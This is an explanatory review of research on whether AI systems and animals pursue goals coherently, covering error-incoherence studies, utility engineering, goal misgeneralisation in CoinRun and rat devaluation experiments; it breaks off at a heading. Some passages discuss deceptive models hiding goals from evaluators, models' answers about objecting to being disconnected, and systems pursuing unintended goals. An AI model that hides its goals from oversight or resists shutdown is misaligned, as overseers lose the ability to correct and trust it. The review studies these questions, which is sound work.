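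The 2025 theorem also doesn't necessarily apply to an agent with one long-term goal, because the procedure depends on giving the agent many different goals. The chess networks described earlier are trained only to win, so the theorem doesn't show that they can predict the results of arbitrary moves. The 2024 theorem does cover agents with a single goal, but only if they can adapt to many changes in their environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting in this way requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging world. An agent can predict that two things will change together without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

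### Beliefs without goals

The world-model theorems avoid the triviality that Shah found in coherence arguments. We can invent beliefs and a utility function that fit an agent acting at random. But Richens and colleagues compare the agent's success with the best possible in its actual environment, so inventing beliefs for it wouldn't help it meet the theorems' conditions.

They also say that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses its model, or whether it uses it to plan. The information is in the agent's pattern of choices. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would pass the same test, just as Block's table would pass a conversation test. So the theorem shows that a general agent contains the information that accurate beliefs would give it. On the causal reading, we would still need to know whether an internal representation of the world produces its actions.

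The case for goals is much weaker, because the theorem takes the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities: a goal, a world model and the agent's behaviour. Planning derives the behaviour from the goal and the model. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the behaviour and the model. Their own procedure derives the model from the behaviour and the goal, so it can't also be used to infer the goal.

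A taxi driver who can take passengers to any address must know the streets, but we can't infer from this where she would go on her day off. Similarly, the agent in the theorem must respond to the goal it receives, but it may have no goal before or afterwards, or it may have a lasting goal of its own, as long as pursuing that goal doesn't push its failure rate on the assigned goals above δ.

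## Do AI models behave more coherently as they become more capable?

The coherence theorems leave open whether capable systems become more consistent in practice. In his "hot mess theory", the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave. People, for example, seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. If so, a superintelligent machine's failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of one wrong goal.

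### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

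The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine learning models. The scientists mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence.

One reason may be that the coherence question combined three ideas: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about a later paper, pointed out that the first two favour anything with one narrow goal. By those criteria, a thermostat would score higher than Google, and a person with many interests would score badly even if those interests never conflicted. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that we may mistake behaviour we don't understand for incoherence. Crows might be as coherent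 as sea anemones, but we can explain less of what crows do.

Less coherent systems can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the system becomes five times as effective. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

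The survey is evidence of how eleven scientists use the word "coherent". Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment and later helped measure the behaviour of AI models directly.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in the same way each time. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

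Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. A model that chooses the same wrong option every time has only bias, whereas one that keeps changing its answer has a lot of variance. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

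The measure is easiest to understand for programming tasks, where each answer either passes or fails a test. Suppose a model passes a particular test in a fraction p of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives:

- Error = 1 − p
- Bias² = (1 − p)²
- Variance = p(1 − p)

For a single test, dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence is the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% therefore becomes much more incoherent by this measure. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt. Error-incoherence can therefore fall as a model improves, if the remaining failures are mostly on tests that the model passes less often. For example, a model that passes one test 90% of the time and another 50% of the time has an error-incoherence of 57%. If it learns to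 pass the first test every time, its error-incoherence drops to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. When repeatedly asked one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

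### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. For every model and task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. They call this their most robust finding.

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by the number of actions the model took. Error-incoherence can differ even when scores are equal. For example, a model that always passes one test and always fails another scores 50% with an error-incoherence of zero. One that passes each test half the time also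 scores 50%, but its error-incoherence is 50%.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that long attempts would produce more varied answers whoever was reasoning, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers to a question seem plausible. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two.

Another result from the paper suggests that length is not the cause. Hägele and colleagues came closest to deliberately changing the length of reasoning when they gave models a larger reasoning budget. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, rather than the reason it fails unpredictably.

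### Larger models

The effect of size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both sets, but on hard questions their variance shrank more slowly than their bias. Partial progress may explain some of this, since a model that used to give the same wrong answer every time will have higher error-incoherence if it starts getting the question right occasionally.

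In his LessWrong post about the paper, RobertM criticises its abstract for selective emphasis. According to the abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but he points out that in most of the experiments incoherence either stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In Google's Gemma3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

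Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, because two of the three kinds of evidence showed a clear increase. But one of those two is his survey of opinions, and the other comes from very small networks trained on an artificial task. The evidence from actual language models is mixed. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues published a summary that describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, which seems right.

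In the artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step to the minimum of a four-dimensional function. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of the program's paths, each 4,096 steps long. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, then had each network take 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the minimum, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

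RobertM objects that the small networks miss the bottom of the valley because they can't reach it, so their bias doesn't show that they have a different objective. "Variance" also means something different here. The networks always take the same path from a given starting point, so their variance must come from differences between starting points, while the language models' variance comes from repeated attempts at the same question. And a network that has learned which step to take from each position is an amortised optimiser, which doesn't need to represent the bottom of the valley. The experiment is better evidence about how small imitation errors add up over a long path than about whether capable systems acquire goals.

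### Can an incoherent system have a goal?

Suppose a developer replaces a model with a stronger one, and both kinds of error shrink:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The stronger model is more than three times as "incoherent", yet it hits its target more reliably and its answers vary less. Someone who predicted its behaviour by assuming it was trying to do the task would be right more often than with the weaker model, so on the descriptive reading it has more intentionality. The 80% describes only the few remaining failures, and means that most of them don't follow a consistent pattern.

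Averaging several answers can also change the score without changing the model. If the developer averages eight independent answers from the stronger model, variance falls to an eighth, or 0.01, while squared bias stays at 0.02, so error-incoherence drops from 80% to 33%. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the science questions and confirmed that variance falls in this way. They note that averaging is often impractical for a system acting in the world, because the system can't undo an action and try again.

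High error-incoherence doesn't show that a capable system lacks goals. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

The more modest claim is that capable systems are unlikely to pursue a *wrong* goal consistently. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its extreme incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. He added that if a system were deceptive, secretly working towards an outcome its developers don't want, this would show up as bias.

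David Johnston, who also took part in the discussion, gave a reason to take the measure seriously. Some people fear that AI will become very good at achieving goals before its developers can control which goals it pursues. Such an AI would pursue its goals effectively, so its failures should usually be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this fear, though Johnston thought a fair summary would call them "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

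RobertM replied that a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent while people were measuring it. This is a serious limitation, because the paper's tasks give a system little reason to reveal a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal of gaining power could still answer chemistry questions to the best of its ability, and its errors would come from gaps in its chemistry knowledge. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, which limits what it can establish about hidden objectives. They also expect bias to dominate if developers train a very capable model on the wrong objective.

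Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, so anyone who measured coherence by consistency would call that player incoherent. The problem doesn't affect questions with one right answer, but it would matter if researchers applied the measure to negotiation or war.

The paper also argues that we should expect incoherence because optimisers make up a vanishingly small part of all the possible systems that change over time. In a reply included in RobertM's post, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, points out that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work hard for every useful property. But developers are working hard to make models complete long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems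 is weak evidence about the systems they will build.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger language models are more consistent in which outcomes they prefer. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 18 open models and five proprietary ones two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

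The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders. Otherwise, a model that always answers "A" would seem to have firm preferences. When the order is reversed, that model chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent.

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assume that a model's valuation of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability that it prefers x to y is then:

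P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

- μₓ and μᵧ are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
- σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of those utilities.
- Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution.

If the parrot's average utility is one unit higher than another outcome's, and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If a single set of utilities predicts most of the model's choices well, its preferences are close to consistent.

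Larger models had firmer preferences and had circular preferences less often. Preferences are circular when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is weaker here, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance. The models could have failed the test, and the smaller ones often did worse, so the result is evidence about what the models say they prefer.

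Mazeika and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that AI systems already have value systems of their own. Consistent answers alone can't establish this. A person can rank a hundred cities by climate consistently without intending to move to any of them. A model might similarly rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them, and larger models would probably do so more accurately. Such a ranking would be stable and nearly free of cycles even if it had no effect on how the model acted as an agent.

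Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This suggests that the answers have a common source that training can change and are not isolated quirks. But that source could be a general view of what people approve of rather than a goal the model is pursuing.

### Ability and effort

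A model may fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that measures of behaviour can confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

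Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce the error to 0.2 centimetres.

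With four blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives an average tower height of 15 centimetres, and always picking the tallest two gives 17. A model that measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres might average only 15.9 because it rushes. It then gains 0.9 centimetres over random picking out of a possible 1.8, so its goal-directedness is 50%. A second model might measure so badly that it could average only 16 centimetres. If it achieves this, it scores 100%, even though its towers are almost the same height as the first model's.

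To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors of that size to the true heights and pick the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

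They used the same approach for three other tasks. In the first, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires comparing many arrangements. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. They were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was only the first step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the newest models tested, came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouraging the models to try harder in the prompt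 helped only a little.

A model's score was fairly similar across tasks, which suggests the score reflects a general tendency. The scores also agreed with other tests, including one that measured whether a model would try again after its tower fell. However, Everitt and colleagues warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same action, so persistence may be a habit.

The method assumes that a large task requires only the abilities tested in the smaller ones. But remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower may be a separate ability. A motivated new driver who can steer and read road signs may still miss a sign while steering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish their results from the usual decline in performance as a model's input gets longer, but this rules out only one explanation of this kind. They also had to leave out "thinking" models because these often invented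 the results of their own actions, so the findings don't cover the kind of model that now does most long tasks.

### Three kinds of consistency

The studies seem to disagree about whether capable models are coherent, but they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | What happens in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Whether a model fails in the same way each time | Mixed results, depending on the difficulty of the task |
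| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a model's stated choices fit one ranking | Choices become more consistent |
| Everitt and colleagues | Whether a model makes full use of its abilities | Two of the newest models scored highest, but eight models are too few to establish a trend |

A student who always skips the last exam question makes consistent errors through lack of effort. Another student may work as hard as possible and still give a different wrong answer to the same question each time. Both may have firm, consistent opinions about which university to attend. Similarly, a language model could rank 500 outcomes without contradicting itself, yet measure a block too few times and fail a programming test on one attempt but not the next.

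The studies also differ in whose goals they examine. Hägele and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues measure how well a model pursues a target that people have given it, so a model could score perfectly and still have no goals between tasks. Only Mazeika and colleagues ask what a model prefers when it has not been given a target. Their results bear most directly on whether models have goals of their own, but their main evidence is what models say when made to choose.

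## What do changes to goals and circumstances reveal?

Changing a system's surroundings may show whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a routine that normally leads to the same result. The best-known test of this kind involves the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside briefly as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the usual version of the story, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

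Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also described a second colony where the wasps soon began dragging the cricket straight in. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Wooldridge. The paragraph that appears to be his source also reports a wasp that broke out of the loop, but he left her out.

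Later experiments were just as mixed. In a test of 31 wasps published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved each wasp's prey up to 15 times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the nest, so they can't skip it without learning a new movement.

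A related wasp looked much more flexible when faced with a different change. She supplies several nests over several days and inspects each one before bringing more caterpillars. Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could add or remove caterpillars. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought to what she found, and one inspection could affect her behaviour into the next day. Yet when Baerends moved her caterpillar at the entrance, she could repeat her routine up to twenty times. A single test therefore shows the flexibility of only one piece of an animal's behaviour.

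Hofstadter's word "sphexish" is still used, though the evidence behind it has not held up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, uses "sphex-ish" for behaviour that seems to pursue a goal but follows brittle rules, and so stops serving the goal when circumstances change slightly. He treats it as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also take a cookie when passing the jar without having decided to. He thinks AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, adapts well to some changes but is brittle in other ways. He also expects fairly advanced AI to stay sphex-ish to some extent, because local rules of thumb are fast and work well in familiar conditions.

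### Belief and desire in a rat

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out a stricter test in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They count an action as intentional only if it depends on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test for both by changing how desirable the outcome is, or whether the action still causes it, and seeing whether the animal adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

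The desire test, known as outcome devaluation, has three steps:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets undesirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. Return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, without delivering any pellets.

The last step has to withhold the pellets because, if pressing still produced food, the rat could learn from the unpleasant result to press less. Without that feedback, an immediate drop in pressing suggests that the rat has combined its knowledge that the lever brings pellets with its separate knowledge that the pellets are now bad. If past rewards had merely strengthened an urge to press, the rat would keep pressing.

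In a 1981 experiment described in *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), Christopher Adams and Dickinson gave rats two kinds of pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other whatever they did. The experimenters then devalued one kind by pairing it with sickness. Rats pressed less when this was the earned kind than when it was the free kind. The comparison was needed because sickness alone might make a rat less active, or put it off the whole box, even if it had no idea what the lever does.

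For the belief test, the experimenter breaks the connection between the lever and the food without making the food less attractive. The usual method, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of the brain research, is to deliver the food whether or not the animal presses. Animals then press less. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both kinds of change.

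Moderately trained rats pass the devaluation test, but rats trained for much longer often keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. The movement and the lever are the same, as is the way the food arrives before the devaluation, but the cause of the pressing seems to have changed. An action can apparently lose its intentionality through practice, while the animal can still pursue goals in other ways. More practice doesn't always have this effect. In one experiment, rats that had to perform a sequence of different responses were still sensitive to devaluation after 60 days.

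The tests are relevant to the causal reading of intentionality, even though the experimenter never looks inside the rat. Something inside the rat must have carried information about the outcome and its current value, and affected whether the rat pressed. The tests don't show what form that information takes.

These changes can also miss a goal that is there. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept that if behaviour doesn't change, either it wasn't intentional or the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, rats switched from hunger to thirst work harder for sugar solution only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result from 1992. Rats that had learned to press for an unfamiliar food when they weren't hungry pressed more when hungry only if they had previously eaten it while hungry. The rats that didn't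 press more may have wanted food, but they hadn't learned how good this food was when they were hungry.

### Chicks that chase their food away

Young chickens provide a clear case of apparent goal pursuit going wrong. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, so the gap grew by 10. To reach the food, the chick had to walk away from it and let the cup catch up.

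Most of the first group of chicks never reliably learned to reach the cup when walking towards it didn't work. Over ten days and 100 trials each, they reached it on 22% of trials if their whole visible surroundings moved with it, and on 35% if only the cup moved. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so walking towards it still worked, and they succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials. When Hershberger switched off the apparatus, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the first chicks had not lost interest in food or forgotten how to walk to it.

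Heyes and Dickinson took the result as evidence that the chicks' approach does not rest on a belief about what approaching achieves. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that reaching the food about 30% of the time might be enough to sustain such a belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a light signalled food, and so pecked at the light. The experimenters then arranged that pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon kept pecking, got no food and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon resumed pecking because it had received food when it did not peck, which is hard to explain if it was acting on a belief about how to get food.

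Hershberger interpreted the chicks' behaviour differently. He thought a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally produces this view. On his account, the experiment disrupted the automatic means and left the intention intact. The best performer among the chicks whose whole surroundings moved gives this account some support. It learned to sidestep along the alley without looking at the cup, used a piece of glitter tape as a sign to stop, and failed only 6 of its last 60 trials. But whenever it stopped too soon or too late and lowered its head, it chased the cup away like the others. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary approach in young chicks doesn't depend on knowing its consequences, but it does little to show that they have no goals.

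### Looking for habits in people

Rats become less sensitive to devaluation with practice, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to show the same effect in people. In one of them, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to press unnecessarily than those who had practised twice. Two of the other experiments repeated the only study that had found the effect in people, which compared one day of training with three.

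Later studies have had more success. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, suspected that laboratory training was too short and too unlike daily life. They gave people a phone game in which they could dig for gold worth real money whenever they liked, at a small cost per visit. On the third or tenth day, a message announced that the warehouse was full, so further visits could only lose money. Estimates from their statistical model imply that people then opened the game about 12% as often as on the previous day if they had trained briefly, and 23% to 28% as often if they had trained for longer. Longer training therefore made a difference, but even then people stopped most of their visits. An index that scored each person separately showed almost no difference, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after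 long.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that makes people's responses inflexible within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and they have not yet compared the results with people's everyday habits.

People may simply form habits slowly. They can also follow an explanation of what has changed and stop themselves, so a strong habit might not show. As de Wit and colleagues point out, a score on these tasks reflects a balance between habit and deliberate control. Someone who keeps pressing a useless pedal may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary one.

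### Agents in a causal graph

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second.

Their example is a mouse on an icy floor with cheese to one side. In a simplified version, the ordinary part of the graph is a chain:

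mouse goes left or right → where it ends up → whether it gets the cheese

The graph also has a second layer for the rules behind each step. These are the mouse's policy, how the floor turns the mouse's movements into a final position, and which positions have cheese. To find the arrows between these rules, an experimenter changes one and checks whether another responds. Suppose she adds a moving belt that carries the mouse left whenever it heads right. If the mouse can learn about the belt, it will start heading the other way, so there is an arrow from the floor's rule to the mouse's policy. Moving the cheese also changes the policy, which gives a second arrow.

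The experimenter can also separate what the mouse wants from how it gets it, by making sure that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the belt, its final position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Scores based on watching behaviour often can't make this distinction, as MacDermott and colleagues proved for their own measure.

For the simple thermostat with a metal strip, the chain is:

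strip opens or closes the switch → boiler runs or stops → room temperature

If someone replaces the boiler with a cooling unit but leaves the wiring alone, the strip still closes the switch when the room is cold, which makes the room colder and keeps the switch closed. The thermostat drives the temperature away from its target for the same reason that Hershberger's chicks chased their food away. Its switching rule doesn't change when the effect of switching changes, so there is no arrow from the heating rule to the switching rule, and the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

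### Who does the adapting?

An engineer who knew about the cooling unit would have wired the thermostat the other way round. If the graph includes both the thermostat and the process that designed it, the missing arrow appears, and the combination counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and make the same point about a neural network that learns by reward. If its developers change the environment and train it again, it will learn a different policy, so the network and its training together are an agent. Once training has stopped, the network may go on doing what used to work, in which case it isn't an agent by itself.

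This matters for intentionality because we are asking about the system's own goals. If only the engineer can adapt the thermostat, the graph is evidence of the engineer's goal of a warm room. The same applies to natural selection. If prey had never got stuck in burrows, digger wasps might have evolved without the inspection visit, but this wouldn't show that any wasp understands what her visit is for. Because evolution makes much behaviour look rational in natural conditions, Heyes and Dickinson recommend testing animals where the usual connections between actions and results no longer hold.

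The answer also depends on how much experience the system gets after the change. A rat with a strong habit keeps pressing for food it doesn't want while no pellets arrive, but it may stop after pressing has produced the unpleasant food a few times. The outcome-devaluation test is designed to exclude this kind of learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition includes it if we count the learning process as part of the system. So a system that only repeats whatever brought reward can be an agent by their definition without acting intentionally by Heyes and Dickinson's. Anyone who reports that a system adapts should therefore also report how much new experience it needed.

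### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have used the same method to find out which of two goals an AI system learned. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, rewarding the network for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" therefore led to the same behaviour, so watching the network during training could not show which goal it had learned.

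The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still dodged obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network had kept its ability but was using it for something its developers had not intended. This happened much less often when a small share of the training levels had the coin elsewhere.

The result is strong evidence that the network wasn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't establish that its goal was to reach the end of the level. A rule such as "keep moving right and avoid whatever kills you" would produce the same runs without representing the end of the level. Levels that finish on the left could test this, although a network that had never had a reason to go left might fail for lack of practice. The term "goal misgeneralisation" therefore implies a little more than the experiment shows.

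Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described other cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one, a simulated agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept losing points. In another, a language model had seen examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as what the number 6 was. It seems more natural to say that the first system wanted to follow its partner than that the second wanted to ask questions. A learned pattern of conversation explains the second system's behaviour just as well.

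More recent work addresses the problem by changing how training situations are chosen. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared ordinary training with methods that favour levels where the system falls furthest short of the best possible result. A system pursuing the unintended goal falls short on levels where the two goals require different behaviour, so these methods give those levels more weight even if they are rare. In their grid-world games, systems trained this way were less likely to pursue the wrong goal, though the methods didn't always succeed. The approach works only if levels that distinguish the two goals are available for training.

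### Acting for the sake of an outcome

Most actions have many results, and an agent acts for the sake of only some of them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offer a way to identify these. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

Suppose a rat values a pellet at 10 and the effort of pressing the lever at −1. The lever also clicks, which the rat doesn't care about. Pressing is worth 9 and not pressing 0, so the rat presses. If the pellet were going to arrive anyway, pressing would still be worth 9 but not pressing would be worth 10, so the pellet was part of the rat's reason for pressing. If the click were going to happen anyway, pressing would still be better, 9 to 0, so the click is only a side effect. The belief test, in which food arrives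 whether or not the animal presses, is close to a physical version of this calculation.

The definition needs refining, because an action can have several aims. Suppose pressing also brought water worth 5, making pressing worth 14. Guaranteeing the pellet alone wouldn't stop the rat, because pressing would still be worth 14 and doing nothing only 10. Guaranteeing both the pellet and the water would stop it, because doing nothing would then be worth 15 and pressing 14. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would remove the reason to act, and count every outcome in that set as intended.

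Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent values and how it thinks the world works. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They use it on both language models and systems trained by reward. Like the rat experiments, this version has the weakness that a system may keep acting because it doesn't know about the guarantee or doesn't believe it. It is easier to ask a language model what it would do if the outcome were guaranteed, but the answer is evidence of what the model predicts or says about itself, and its behaviour may differ.

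### Passing after practice

A system can also pass these tests for the wrong reason. If developers train a second CoinRun network on levels with the coin in every possible place, it will probably go to the coin wherever they put it. That rules out a fixed habit of running to the right, but the network may have learned a direct link between seeing a coin and moving towards it, much like the chicks' link between food and approaching. To find out, the developers could reverse the controls, so that pressing left moves the character right. If the character then kept moving away from the coin, the network would have learned how to approach coins only when the controls work normally.

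Even this test would be less informative if the developers had also included reversed controls in training. The network might have learned one set of responses for each arrangement of the controls and a way to recognise which arrangement it was in. It would then adapt at once, without new feedback, and an observer couldn't tell whether it had worked out the consequences of its actions or switched to responses it had learned in training.

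An experimenter can choose changes that the system has never encountered. This is fairly easy with a caged rat whose whole history she knows. It is much harder with a language model, because its training text describes people changing their plans in many ways and its developers may have trained it on thousands of tasks with altered instructions. Outsiders usually can't check which tasks were used.

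## What do experiments inside a system reveal?

When researchers can't check what a system practised in training, they can sometimes look inside it to see how it produces its behaviour. This matters for the causal reading because the same behaviour can have different causes. A system can also be more capable than its behaviour suggests. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards.

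Neural networks suit this kind of research well. For each input, a network calculates lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, until it reaches an output. An experimenter can record any activation, change one, and run the network again on exactly the same input, which is not possible with an animal such as a rat.

### Present or used?

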